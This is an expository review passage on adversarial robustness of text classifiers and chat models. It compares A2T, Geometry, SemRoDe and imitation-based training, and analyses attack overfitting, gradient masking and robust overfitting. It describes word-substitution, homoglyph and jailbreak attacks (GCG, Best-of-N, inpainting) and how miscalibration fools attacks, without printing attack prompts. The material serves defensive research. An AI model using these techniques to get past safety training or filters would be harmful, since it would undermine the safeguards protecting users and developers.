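Yoo and Qi came close to testing how well a trained classifier resists an unseen attack. They trained BERT with each of two attacks, A2T and A2T-MLM, and then tested it with both. The attacks differ only in that A2T takes its substitutes from counter-fitted word vectors, while A2T-MLM takes them from a masked language model. Yoo and Qi attacked 1,000 random test texts from each of four datasets: IMDB, Rotten Tomatoes (single-sentence film reviews), Yelp (business reviews) and SNLI. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

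| Test attack | Training | IMDB | Rotten Tomatoes | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | Ordinary | 42.9% | 20.9% | 25.4% | 53.3% |
| A2T | A2T | 12.7% | 13.2% | 11.5% | 15.6% |
| A2T | A2T-MLM | 34.5% | 18.9% | 21.0% | 47.2% |
| A2T-MLM | Ordinary | 76.6% | 37.7% | 47.1% | 77.9% |
| A2T-MLM | A2T | 61.7% | 33.2% | 42.5% | 76.7% |
| A2T-MLM | A2T-MLM | 48.3% | 24.7% | 27.9% | 37.1% |

On SNLI, training with A2T cut A2T's success rate from 53.3% to 15.6% but lowered A2T-MLM's only from 77.9% to 76.7%. Training with A2T-MLM more than halved A2T-MLM's success rate but lowered A2T's by only six points. In every column, training with an attack helped much more against that attack than training with the other one did. Some of A2T-MLM's substitutions reverse the meaning of a text, so its success rate shouldn't fall to zero even against a perfect classifier. But that can't explain why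 training with A2T barely lowered the rate on SNLI, since training with A2T-MLM lowered it by about 41 points.

More robustness carried over on IMDB, where A2T training lowered A2T-MLM's success rate by about 15 points. The search for adversarial examples may explain only part of this drop, because training on reviews altered by the SSMBA rewriting method, with no attempt to fool the classifier, lowered the rate by 17 points. Back-translation lowered it by about eight. With RoBERTa instead of BERT, SSMBA lowered the rate from 81.5% to 57.0%, while A2T training lowered it only to 69.8%.

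Yoo and Qi drew a more favourable conclusion, mainly from a second test with four published attacks. The next table shows the attacks' success rates against BERT before and after A2T training.

| Test attack | IMDB | Rotten Tomatoes | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.0% → 66.0% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 55.9% → 57.9% | 97.5% → 92.2% |
| BAE | 60.5% → 46.7% | 52.6% → 51.5% | 37.8% → 34.4% | 76.7% → 75.9% |
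| PWWS | 87.5% → 70.9% | 82.1% → 80.4% | 67.9% → 65.4% | 98.5% → 97.5% |
| PSO | 43.8% → 16.5% | 81.6% → 73.2% | 40.3% → 26.4% | 92.1% → 89.1% |

Yoo and Qi made 64 such comparisons across both models and both training attacks. Adversarial training lowered the attack's success rate in all but five. They found the reductions especially surprising for PWWS and PSO, which take their substitutes from WordNet and HowNet.

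The count is right, but it doesn't distinguish a one-point fall from a 27-point fall. In the 32 comparisons for A2T training, the success rate rose in two, fell by less than five points in 13, by five to ten points in eight, and by more than ten in nine. Seven of the nine large falls are on IMDB, and the other two are for PSO on Yelp. With 1,000 test texts, chance alone could produce a change of a point or so. On these results, A2T training gives useful protection against new substitutions on long film reviews and little on the other datasets, except against PSO.

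The worst-over-attacks rate shows the difference between datasets more clearly. Yoo and Qi report each attack separately, so the highest single rate gives only a lower limit. On IMDB, that limit fell from 87.5% to 70.9% after A2T training. On SNLI, it fell only from 98.5% to 97.5%, so the training barely reduced the success of PWWS.

An attack can make substitutions that a model didn't see in training even if it draws its words from the same source. TextFooler shares A2T's source of substitutes but applies looser rules, which were enough to undo most of the benefit of A2T training outside IMDB. On Yelp, TextFooler succeeded slightly more often against the A2T-trained BERT than against the ordinary one, and its success rate rose by almost 12 points after A2T-MLM training.

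The source of the substitute words does matter, though. BAE and A2T-MLM both get theirs from a masked language model, and in seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset, A2T-MLM training lowered BAE's success rate more than A2T training did. On SNLI, BAE's success rate against BERT fell from 76.7% to 60.9% after A2T-MLM training, but only to 75.9% after A2T training.

Yoo and Qi also tested the A2T-trained BERT on 1,000 stored TextFooler examples that had fooled the ordinarily trained model on IMDB, and it labelled 94% of them correctly. But when TextFooler attacked the A2T-trained model afresh, it succeeded 66.0% of the time. On SNLI, the A2T-trained model labelled 42% of the stored examples correctly, and a fresh attack succeeded 92.2% of the time. Because stored examples exploit another model's weaknesses, accuracy on them can show that a model has changed but is a poor measure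 of how hard it is to attack.

### Other defences against new substitutes

Meng and colleagues obtained much more transfer by generating Geometry Attack examples in every batch. Their results for AG's News appeared earlier, and their results for three other datasets are below. One of these, DBpedia, is a collection of Wikipedia entries sorted by topic. The figures are attack success rates on texts that the model had classified correctly.

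| Test attack | IMDB | Yelp | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry (the training attack) | 98.7% → 51.4% | 94.6% → 38.8% | 79.6% → 13.9% |
| TextFooler | 99.0% → 75.3% | 94.3% → 52.4% | 79.3% → 16.5% |
| PWWS | 99.2% → 79.1% | 97.0% → 62.7% | 46.7% → 17.7% |
| BAE | 54.0% → 35.1% | 42.1% → 22.2% | 14.3% → 10.9% |

On DBpedia, the protection against TextFooler was almost as good as against the training attack, but it was clearly weaker on the two sets of reviews. Successful attacks on the trained models were also more conspicuous. On IMDB, TextFooler had to replace an average of 12.7% of the words in a review, up from 6.5%.

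The contrast with A2T is sharpest on Yelp, where Meng and colleagues' training lowered TextFooler's success rate by about 42 points and A2T training raised it by two. Several differences could be responsible. Meng and colleagues trained on 560,000 Yelp reviews, and Yoo and Qi on 30,000. The Geometry Attack altered texts throughout training, while A2T supplied a batch of examples once per epoch. Each Geometry substitute also has to be both a masked language model's suggestion, as in BAE, and a neighbour in the counter-fitted vectors, as in TextFooler, so the training covered some of the substitutes those attacks use. PWWS uses neither source, and on IMDB and Yelp it was the most successful unseen attack after training. But TextFooler was nearly as successful on IMDB, so the shared sources can explain at most part of the difference.

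A comparison of several defences gave different results. In *SemRoDe*, Formento, Feng and colleagues (2024) attacked BERT on Rotten Tomatoes with four sources of substitutes. One was GloVe, a set of word vectors without the adjustment for antonyms. The table gives robust accuracy for some of the training methods they compared. FreeLB++ is a version of FreeLB that allows larger embedding perturbations.

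| Training | PWWS (WordNet) | BERT-Attack (masked model) | TextFooler (counter-fitted) | TextBugger (GloVe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21.2% | 32.6% | 13.8% | 5.8% |
| TextFooler examples added | 21.0% | 31.6% | 11.8% | 4.0% |
| A2T | 18.0% | 32.6% | 13.8% | 3.8% |
| FreeLB++ | 26.6% | 32.4% | 16.4% | 3.8% |
| SemRoDe, PWWS examples | 37.0% | 45.8% | 38.2% | 28.2% |
| SemRoDe, TextFooler examples | 37.8% | 44.6% | 39.0% | 28.6% |

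Adding TextFooler examples to the training data didn't protect BERT even against TextFooler. None of the six rival methods that Formento and colleagues tried got above 20% accuracy under that attack. A2T training didn't help either, which agrees with Yoo and Qi's own results for Rotten Tomatoes.

SemRoDe adds a penalty to the training loss for the distance between two groups of vectors, those BERT produces for original texts and those it produces for altered ones. Training brings the two groups closer as wholes, without pairing each text with its own altered version. In the last two rows of the table, a model trained on PWWS examples resisted TextFooler almost as well (38.2%) as one trained on TextFooler examples (39.0%). Training on examples from BERT-Attack or TextBugger gave similar results. So the advantage of training on the same attack used in testing, which is so strong in A2T's tables,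 isn't inevitable.

Formento and colleagues designed SemRoDe and ran the rival methods themselves, so an independent repeat would be useful. All four test attacks relied on a greedy search. Even with the new penalty, the model failed on more than half of the texts under every attack. Some of the failures under TextBugger may have occurred because the attack replaced words with their antonyms, which GloVe vectors can place close together.

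### Typos, look-alike letters and paraphrases

The most direct recent test of attacks that make another kind of change comes from spam filtering. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained BERT to recognise spam text messages and then altered the spam in nine ways. Six were visible edits, such as inserting, deleting or swapping characters. The other three exploited the way computers encode text. One inserted invisible characters, one used hidden codes that make a phone show characters in a different order from how they are stored, and one replaced letters with homoglyphs, which are lookalike characters from another script, such as the Cyrillic "а" for the Latin "a".

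Salman and colleagues retrained the model on only two of these alterations, inserted characters and invisible characters, and compared it with a model trained on the full range. The table shows the share of altered spam each model caught, for three alterations the first model was not trained on.

| Unseen alteration | Ordinary training | Trained on two alterations | Trained on the full range |
|---|---|---|---|
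| Changed spacing | 94.1% | 96.4% | 98.7% |
| Hidden reordering | 86.5% | 94.2% | 98.2% |
| Homoglyphs | 41.3% | 79.7% | 99.5% |

On the other four unseen alterations, the model trained on two alterations came within 0.3 points of the fully trained model or slightly beat it, but against homoglyphs it scored 19.8 points lower. Salman and colleagues conclude that robustness carries over within a class of alterations but not reliably between classes, and call this "class-bounded" generalisation.

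That may well be right, but the figures support it less firmly than the wording suggests. The ordinary model already caught at least 94% of the messages with visible edits, so training could add only a few points. The two-alteration training achieved about two thirds of the available improvement for homoglyphs and for reordering, and about half for spacing, which belongs to the familiar class. For a spam filter the absolute gap still matters more, since a fifth of the homoglyph messages got through.

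Salman and colleagues also prepared the altered messages beforehand and did not adapt them to the retrained models, so a fresh attack might do better, as with the stored TextFooler examples. Unlike most studies of this kind, theirs checked whether the alterations survive delivery to a real phone. Homoglyphs and invisible characters survived, but the hidden reordering codes did not.

Paraphrases appear to be difficult to defend against even when defenders expect them. *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025) describes a competition to detect machine-written text, in which teams could use the code that generated the attacks. Alterations that fool an unprepared detector, such as inserting spaces or deleting "a" and "the", were easy to defend against. Homoglyphs, paraphrases and synonyms remained the hardest, with scores of 49.2%, 60.6% and 61.3% respectively. The organisers suggest that simple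 preprocessing doesn't undo a paraphrase or a synonym, and that the resulting text is often quite unlike ordinary machine-written text.

Neither study trained a model on word substitutions and then tested it with typos or paraphrases, so both are only indirect evidence about word-substitution training. They do show that a model can resist some kinds of unseen change and not others. Before any adversarial training, BERT resisted most spelling changes in spam, but replacing letters with identical-looking ones from another alphabet fooled it more than half the time.

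### Examples written by people

People trying to fool a classifier can change all of the original wording. In *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) asked whether training on automatic attacks helps against attacks written by people. They used two collections of examples that crowd workers built over several rounds. In each round, the workers wrote examples to fool a model, and researchers then trained a stronger model on those examples for the next round.

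In the first collection, ANLI, a model must decide whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. Sinha and colleagues took a BERT model trained on ordinary examples and on the first-round attacks written by people. They trained it further on automatic variations of those attacks, then tested it on all three rounds. The model was not trained on rounds 2 and 3.

| Added to the training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
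|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.1% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| TextFooler variants | 24.1% | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| BERT-Attack variants | 35.1% | 29.0% | 31.3% |
| Direct imitation | 48.2% | 39.1% | 40.2% |
| Steered imitation | 50.1% | 43.4% | 39.9% |

On the later rounds, the starting model did no better than guessing, which would score about 33% with three possible answers. Training it on word substitutions lowered its accuracy on round 2 and raised it by at most two points on round 3. Accuracy also fell considerably on round 1, by 20 points with TextFooler variants.

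Imitation worked much better. For direct imitation, Sinha and colleagues trained T5, a language model that generates text, on the first-round attacks. It learned to write statements like the human-written ones when given a passage and an intended answer. The steered version adds a small classifier, which nudges the generator towards the intended answer as it picks each word. This version often recombines phrases from real attacks. For example, it combined a statement about the population of Nassau County with one about a resort at Crystal Mountain to produce a statement about the population of Crystal Mountain.

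The improvement seems to come from the human attacks and not just the generator. When Sinha and colleagues trained the direct imitator on ordinary examples instead of human attacks, accuracy was 28.1% on round 2 and 29.4% on round 3. The method also needs a fair number of human attacks. With about 1,000, direct imitation still raised accuracy to roughly 36% on both rounds, but with 200 or fewer it gave no improvement.

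Wrong labels may account for some of the damage word substitution did here, but they can't be the whole reason. When Sinha and colleagues checked 100 TextFooler variants by hand, only 51 had the right label. Changing one word in a statement can easily change whether it follows from a passage, and a stricter attack might have done less harm. Of 100 steered imitations, 78 had the right label. Only 39 of 100 direct imitations did, yet training on those helped.

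An attack's success rate also did not predict how useful its examples would be for training. TextFooler variants were the least useful, but counting only correctly labelled examples, they fooled the starting model 98% of the time, compared with 87% for direct imitations and 88% for steered ones.

The evidence for imitation is much weaker on the second collection, which contains hateful and harmless posts. Sinha and colleagues measured the area under the curve, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen hateful post a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. The starting model had learned from rounds 1 and 2 and scored 0.78 on round 3 and 0.77 on round 4. With word substitutions added, it scored 0.76 or 0.77 on both. Direct imitation scored 0.77 and 0.76. Steered imitation scored 0.80 and 0.79, but the standard errors were about 0.02, so the improvement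 could be due to chance. On round 2, word substitutions raised the score from 0.76 to 0.78, perhaps because people had made half of this collection by changing a few words of existing posts.

Even training on attacks written by people gave limited protection against later ones. On ANLI, adding the first round to the training data lowered the success rate of first-round attacks from 78% to 56%. The rate fell only from 73% to 67% for second-round attacks and stayed at 71% for third-round attacks. People wrote the later rounds against stronger models, which may be why training on the first round helped so little against them.

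Sinha and colleagues tested their models on later rounds of examples, which people had already written to fool other models. Nobody attacked the new models directly. People who could query them might quickly find new weaknesses, as a new TextFooler search did against the A2T-trained BERT. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also report that training on imitations lowered accuracy on the ordinary examples the model had first learned from.

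## Why a model can overfit to its training attack

Training BERT with A2T on SNLI cut A2T's own success rate by almost 38 points, but lowered the success rates of four published attacks by about five points at most. This is attack overfitting, in which a model gains robustness against its training attack that does not carry over to unseen attacks.

A model can overfit to its training attack because training lowers the loss on the variants that one attack finds for one collection of texts. The model can lower that loss and still be wrong on other variants or other texts. It can also lower the loss by making the attack's search fail. Several mechanisms lead to these outcomes, and each can be identified by a different test.

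### An attack finds only part of the perturbation set

Min-max training should lower the highest loss in the perturbation set $S(x)$. In practice, the attack returns a single variant, $a_\theta(x)$, and its loss can't exceed the maximum:

$$L(\theta, a_\theta(x), y)\;\le\;\max_{x'\in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y)$$

The left side is therefore a lower bound on the right. Training lowers the left side, but the inequality doesn't guarantee that the right side will also fall.

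This example uses four variants of "The plot is clever and the cast is superb", with invented losses. A two-label classifier misclassifies a text when its loss on that text is above $\ln 2$, about 0.69. The attack is a greedy search that never reaches the last variant.

| Changed words | Can the attack reach it? | Loss before training (invented) | Loss after training (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
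| ingenious | Yes | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| terrific | Yes | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| ingenious, terrific | Yes | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| ensemble, terrific | No | 1.8 | 2.3 |

The highest loss the attack can find falls from 1.6 to 0.4, so the text now counts as robust, but the true maximum has risen from 1.8 to 2.3. This could happen because the attack changes "clever" and "superb" but never "cast". The model can then lower its training loss by relying more on "cast", which makes replacing that word more damaging. Running the same attack again during training wouldn't help, because it would miss the same variant.

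Huang and colleagues measured a model's accuracy on typing errors in two ways: under the HotFlip attack and under a check of every variant. Training against HotFlip widened the difference between the two from 26 to 49 percentage points, although accuracy under the full check also improved.

A researcher can test for this mechanism by changing only the search and keeping the model, texts and perturbation set the same. The stronger search can use a larger budget or a different method for long texts, and can check every allowed perturbation for short ones. If its lead over the training attack grows after training, the model has improved mainly on the perturbations that the training attack tries. In Ivgi and Berant's tests on IMDB, BFF's lead over TextFooler grew from 20 to 25 points after offline training with TextFooler.

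### Recognising the attack instead of ignoring the change

A model can also classify altered inputs correctly by learning patterns in the changes the attack makes. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and found that the classifiers did better on adversarial images than on unaltered ones. They called the cause label leaking. The attack uses the correct label to compute its change to the image, so the change carries information about the label that the model can learn to use.

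The attacks most prone to this take a single step:

$$x' = x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

The attack moves every pixel value up or down by the same amount $\varepsilon$, in a pattern that depends on the correct label $y$. Using an attack that doesn't need the correct label does not always remove the effect. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same effect with such an attack. For some step sizes, moving an image in the direction meant to raise the loss slightly lowered it. The paper attributes this to training on one-step examples, so a leaked label may be only part of the explanation.

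In 2020, Wong and colleagues described a more sudden failure called catastrophic overfitting. When an image model is trained against a single-step attack, its accuracy against multi-step attacks can collapse while its accuracy against the single-step attack stays high. A single-step attack relies on the loss rising in a straight line. Suppose the loss is 0.1 at the original image, 1.5 after half a step and 0.1 again after a full step. The single-step attack jumps over the peak, but an attack that takes smaller steps finds it.

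*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) had already shown that single-step training has a solution of this kind, in which the model reaches the lowest possible training loss by making its loss too curved for a straight-line estimate to be reliable. According to the paper, Kurakin and colleagues' ImageNet model resisted single-step attacks but remained vulnerable to multi-step ones.

Word-substitution attacks don't take a single step along a gradient, so these results don't apply to them directly. But the conditions for label leaking are present in text. TextFooler and A2T both use the correct label to decide which words to replace, so they tend to replace praise in positive reviews and criticism in negative ones. Readers also often notice signs of the substitutions, as Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey showed. A model could learn to associate certain odd substitutes with positive reviews. That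 association is correct for a good synonym such as "ingenious", but for a clumsy substitute the model has learned only a pattern in the attack's substitutions, which another attack may not produce. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* considers a related explanation, based on simple cues, for results with small models.

The usual way of measuring accuracy under attack for text would hide label leaking. It counts a text as a failure if the model mislabels the original, so accuracy under attack can never exceed ordinary accuracy. To find the effect Kurakin and colleagues saw, a researcher would have to score the altered versions separately, including those whose originals the model mislabels.

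A result from Yoo and Qi suggests that A2T training does teach a model to ignore substitutions. BERT represents each text as one vector before classifying it. After A2T training on IMDB and other datasets, the average distance between the vectors of an original text and its altered version was smaller for all six attacks they tried. But they measured this on stored examples that had fooled the ordinary model, so it doesn't show how the A2T-trained model handles new attacks run against it. The distance would also shrink if training moved all texts closer together, so the distances between unrelated texts would be a useful comparison.

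A more direct test is to insert the training attack's clumsier substitutes into texts with the opposite label to the one they accompanied in training. If the model treats them as cues for that label, its predictions will shift towards it. There is no reason to expect this shift from a model that has merely never seen some of the variants.

### Conflicts between perturbation sets

A developer could add more kinds of attack to the training, but this works less well if resisting one kind makes a model weaker against another.

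A small invented example shows how such a conflict can arise. A classifier weighs two pieces of evidence, one strong word and the combined effect of all the other words. Each is worth $+1$ in a positive review and $-1$ in a negative one. The score is $a$ times the strong word plus $b$ times the rest, and a score above zero means "positive". One attack can replace the strong word with a synonym that the model reads as $-1$. Another can make small changes throughout the text that turn the rest from $+1$ to $-1$. On a positive review, the classifier needs

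$$b-a>0 \quad\text{under the word attack, and}\quad a-b>0 \quad\text{under the other.}$$

No values of $a$ and $b$ satisfy both. Training against the word attack makes $b$ larger relative to $a$, which the other attack exploits.

Tramèr and Boneh proved in 2019 that such conflicts exist in a simplified classification problem. They also found that image models trained against several kinds of perturbation were less robust to each kind than models trained against that kind alone.

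The conflict in the example depends on the two pieces of evidence having fixed values. A neural network can change how it represents words, for instance by giving "ingenious" nearly the same vector as "clever", and then neither attack works. People can read both altered reviews correctly, so the task itself does not rule out a model that does the same. A conflict is unavoidable only when the substitution sets require different labels for the same text. This can happen when the sets are loose, because a model may then have to label an "unconvincing" performance positive in one training example and negative in another.

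Yoo and Qi's results contain a possible case of incompatible perturbation sets. On Yelp, training BERT with A2T-MLM raised TextFooler's success rate by almost 12 points and PWWS's from 67.9% to 72.2%. On IMDB, it raised TextFooler's from 85.0% to 88.2%. But the same training lowered all three rates for RoBERTa, with TextFooler's on IMDB falling from 95.2% to 72.9%. Incompatible perturbation sets should have made both models more vulnerable.

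Another possible explanation for the BERT results is that the training damaged the model more generally. After A2T-MLM training on Yelp, BERT's accuracy on ordinary Yelp reviews fell by only half a percentage point, but its accuracy on IMDB reviews, which it had not trained on, fell from 88.3% to 85.0%. Wrongly labelled substitutions could have caused both this drop and the greater vulnerability to TextFooler.

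Training one model on both perturbation sets would help show whether the sets conflict or the original model just wasn't trained on the second one. If they conflict, the joint model will be less robust to each attack than a model trained on that attack alone, even with plenty of examples of both. If they don't, the joint model should come close to the robustness of both single-attack models.

### Too few training texts

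Besides failing against new attacks, a model can fail against the attack it was trained on when the texts are new. Researchers call this robust overfitting.

Rice and colleagues described robust overfitting in image classifiers in 2020. Training usually lowers the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, towards the end. They found that the loss on attacked training images then keeps falling while the loss on attacked test images begins to rise, according to the summary in *Exploring Robust Overfitting for Pre-trained Language Models* (Zhu and Rao, 2023). *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) links this to the model memorising its training examples.

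In *On Robust Overfitting*, Tian and Mao (2023) suggest as a further explanation that the altered examples themselves become less useful. They saved copies of a model at several points in adversarial training, used each copy to alter the training data, and trained a new model on each altered dataset in the ordinary way. Among copies saved after robust overfitting had set in, later ones produced new models that generalised less well.

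Zhu and Rao looked for the same pattern in text by training BERT on SST-2 for up to 100 epochs. They used FreeLB and two related methods, TAVAT and InfoBERT, all of which perturb embeddings instead of words. The loss on attacked training sentences reached roughly zero within a few epochs, while the loss on attacked test sentences rose throughout training. When they attacked the training sentences again from new random starting points, the models still got nearly all of them right at first, which suggests memorisation.

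Standard remedies for overfitting did little. Increasing dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, stopped the rise in test loss only at levels so high that accuracy was poor. Penalising large parameters did not stop it either. The method that worked best was flooding, which replaces the training loss $J_0$ with

$$J=|J_0-b|+b$$

where $b$ is a small number. With $b=0.1$, a loss of 0.04 becomes 0.16, so training pushes the original loss back up instead of driving it to zero. This makes it harder for the model to memorise its examples, and its success supports Zhu and Rao's explanation.

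Their evidence has limits when applied to word-substitution training. The loss can rise just because the model has become more confident in its wrong answers. If the probability of the correct label falls from 30% to 2%, for example, the loss rises from 1.2 to 3.9, but the answer was already wrong. They also trained for 100 epochs, far more than the three or four used by Ivgi and Berant and by Yoo and Qi.

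A researcher can detect robust overfitting by running the training attack on training texts and new ones. If the attack succeeds much more often on the new texts, the model has learned too little from its data. A2T training does fairly well on this check, because the large falls in the attack's success rate were on test texts. Too little data therefore can't be the main reason A2T training gave so little protection against other attacks.

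### Two sources of error in chat models

Training data are a bigger problem for chat models, because people can word a harmful request in so many ways. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, separate this problem from the weakness of the attack. Let $\ell$ be the true highest loss around a prompt and $\hat{\ell}$ the highest loss that the training attack finds. Let $q$ be the distribution of prompts that the model might face and $\mathcal{D}$ the set of training prompts. Their distinction can then be written as

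$$\mathbb{E}_q[\ell]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[\hat{\ell}]=\underbrace{\big(\mathbb{E}_q[\ell]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[\ell]\big)}_{\text{data-coverage error}}+\underbrace{\big(\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[\ell]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[\hat{\ell}]\big)}_{\text{optimisation error}}$$

During training, the developer sees only $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[\hat{\ell}]$. Optimisation error is the gap between the attack's lower bound and the true maximum, averaged over the training prompts. Data-coverage error arises because the training prompts don't represent all other prompts. Hu and colleagues give the example of a request rewritten in the past tense or translated into another language. Such a prompt is ordinary text, but it may be far from anything in the training set.

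They tested the distinction by training Llama-3-8B in three ways. The first was CAT, which perturbs embeddings and mainly addresses optimisation error. The second used a wide range of prompts generated by another language model, without perturbations, to address data coverage. The third combined the two. The table shows attack success rates on 100 harmful requests. Best-of-N tries many randomly altered copies of a request, and inpainting uses a language model to write a prompt that would naturally lead to a given harmful answer.

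| Training | GCG | Best-of-N | Inpainting | At least one of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 39% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| CAT | 4% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Generated prompts only | 20% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| Both | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

CAT stopped nearly all the GCG and Best-of-N attacks but few of the inpainting ones. Training on the generated prompts did roughly the reverse. With either method alone, at least one attack succeeded on 88% of the requests, and only combining them lowered this figure. This is good evidence that the two errors are separate and that fixing one does little to fix the other.

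The inpainting results are a less convincing measure of data coverage because Hu and colleagues generated their training prompts with the same method. They used different harmful requests for training and testing, but the attack's low success rates may still partly reflect robustness to a familiar attack. Their main results don't include past-tense or translated requests, which would have been a more independent test.

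Hu and colleagues also varied the number of generated prompts for each harmful behaviour. Raising it from 1 to 16 lowered inpainting's success rate from 54% to 22%. (The rate was 32% for the main model, which also had 16, so the exact level varies between their experiments.) Training on the 16 least effective of 1,000 prompts left the success rate at 61%, which is worse than training on one effective prompt. More data helps only if it covers the prompts that are likely to work.

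Hu and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the loss on generated prompts can differ from the loss on real ones. Suppose the loss is never larger than $M$, and the distributions of generated and real prompts for each harmful answer differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in total variation, averaged over answers. The average worst-case losses on the two then differ by at most $2M\varepsilon$. (Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions assign to the same set of prompts.) If the loss can't be negative, the difference can't exceed $M$ anyway, so the limit is informative only when $\varepsilon$ is below 0.5. Nobody knows the real distribution of harmful prompts, so it is hard to tell whether $\varepsilon$ is that small.

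### When the attack's search signal is spoiled

An attack can fail on a text even though the model has learned nothing useful. Most attacks need a gradient or changes in the model's probabilities to identify promising alterations. If training makes these signals uninformative, the attack has little to guide its search, although the adversarial examples still exist. Researchers call this gradient masking. Catastrophic overfitting also involves gradient masking, and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, reports a finding that gradient masking accounted for most of the robustness that single-step training gives image models.

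Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, found a form of masking in text classifiers. A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. Dividing the model's scores $l_c$ by a number $T$, the temperature, changes its confidence:

$$P(c\mid x;T)=\frac{\exp(l_c/T)}{\sum_i \exp(l_i/T)}$$

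The model becomes less confident as the temperature rises, but its predicted label never changes because the highest score stays highest.

Suppose the score for "positive" is 4 points above the score for "negative", and replacing a word narrows the gap to 3. At a temperature of 1, the probability of "positive" falls from 98.2% to 95.3%, and an attack can use this drop to identify the replacement as worth keeping. At a temperature of 0.1, the gaps become 40 and 30, and both probabilities round to 1 in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so the attack can't use them to distinguish useful replacements from useless ones.

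Raina and colleagues tested this with DeBERTa, a pretrained model, on Rotten Tomatoes. Besides changing the temperature directly, they tried training methods that accidentally make models overconfident. The overconfidence came from gradient normalisation, which rescales the gradients used in training. It is part of Danskin's descent direction, an adversarial training method that had shown promise on images. The table gives accuracy under attacks, including DeepWordBug, which misspells words. Where there are two figures, the second is the accuracy after Raina and colleagues recalibrated the model for the attack.

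| Model | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.8% | 20.4% | 20.1% |
| Ordinary, with a low temperature | 54.4% → 17.8% | 59.3% → 20.5% | 65.6% → 21.6% |
| Ordinary, with normalised gradients | 47.2% → 18.8% | 53.0% → 21.4% | 59.1% → 21.1% |
| Danskin's descent direction | 56.5% → 18.4% | 61.1% → 23.1% | 66.7% → 22.9% |
| Embedding perturbations, with normalised gradients | 58.0% → 17.7% | 64.5% → 25.2% | 67.0% → 25.7% |

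Changing the temperature alone tripled accuracy under TextFooler, although it did not change the label the model gave to any text. Recalibration removed the whole gain. The adversarially trained models kept an improvement of a few points against PWWS and DeepWordBug and almost none against TextFooler.

To recalibrate a model, the attacker picks the temperature that gives the highest probability to the correct labels of some unaltered texts. The attacker then uses the rescaled scores to search for adversarial examples, and tries those examples on the original model. This worked poorly on models that Raina and colleagues had made extremely underconfident. For those, they searched directly for the temperature that made the attack most effective, which brought accuracy under TextFooler back down to 17.8%. Both methods need access to the model's scores, and the direct search also takes many more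 queries. Reusing examples that had fooled the ordinary model also lowered accuracy, but by less than recalibration did.

Masking of this kind has the opposite effect to attack overfitting. An extreme temperature spoils the signal for any attack that relies on the model's probabilities, so the model appears to resist attacks it was never trained on. Masking therefore explains suspiciously good transfer better than poor transfer. Spoiled gradients also cannot explain the A2T results. A2T and A2T-MLM rank words with the same kind of gradient, so spoiled gradients should have weakened both attacks, but on SNLI, A2T-MLM succeeded almost as often after A2T training as before it.

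Raina and colleagues' results also include a more genuine case of uneven robustness. Adding DeepWordBug's misspellings to the training data raised accuracy against DeepWordBug by 17 points, but against TextFooler, PWWS and BAE by only three to six. The same accuracies appear among their calibrated results, so the gain seems to be real. (The figures match to two decimal places, which may mean that the researchers reused them without repeating the test.)

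If accuracy under attack drops sharply after recalibration, much of that accuracy was due to masking. It makes sense to run this test first, because a larger search budget or a new set of texts reveals little if the attack can't identify promising alterations.

### Why a fixed attack doesn't always lead to overfitting

These mechanisms make attack overfitting possible, but none of them makes it certain. The lower-bound argument loses its force when the training attack is good enough. Suppose that, for every version of the model during training, the attack finds a variant whose loss is within $\gamma$ of the true maximum:

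$$\max_{x'\in S(x)} L(\theta,x',y)\;\le\; L(\theta,a_\theta(x),y)+\gamma$$

If $\gamma$ is small, lowering the loss that the attack finds must also lower the upper bound on the true maximum. In the example with four variants, the gap grew from 0.2 before training to 1.9 afterwards, so an attack that worked well against the old model worked poorly against the new one. The search therefore has to stay strong as the model changes, which is a reason to generate examples during training and to use a search that can undo a poor choice.

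Ivgi and Berant's online BFF training has both features, and its robustness carried over to TextFooler, random search and a genetic attack on the same substitution set. Huang and colleagues' full checks are a stricter test. Their synonym sets were small, and their model trained against HotFlip was almost as accurate under the full check as under HotFlip. Because HotFlip is a fairly simple greedy attack, this result suggests that a small perturbation set can make up for a limited search.

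The attack does not have to find every harmful variant, since even training on randomly chosen variants made Ivgi and Berant's classifiers more robust.

This defence of adversarial training applies only within a perturbation set. Even a perfect search can't correct a bad list of synonyms, and even a good list doesn't cover misspellings. Training on DeepWordBug's misspellings gives modest gains against synonym attacks, which suggests that some robustness transfers between perturbation sets, but much less than the model gains against the training attack.

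Raina and colleagues also improved robustness without using a training attack, so the model had none to overfit to. They divided the model's scores by 200 during training, which brings the probabilities of the labels closer together, so the model has to learn scores that are further apart. After calibration, accuracy rose from 18.8% to 26.8% under TextFooler, from 21.4% to 31.5% under PWWS and from 21.1% to 35.2% under DeepWordBug, while ordinary accuracy fell by one point. Accuracy improved under all the attacks they tried, but the model still got about 65% or more of the texts wrong under each one.

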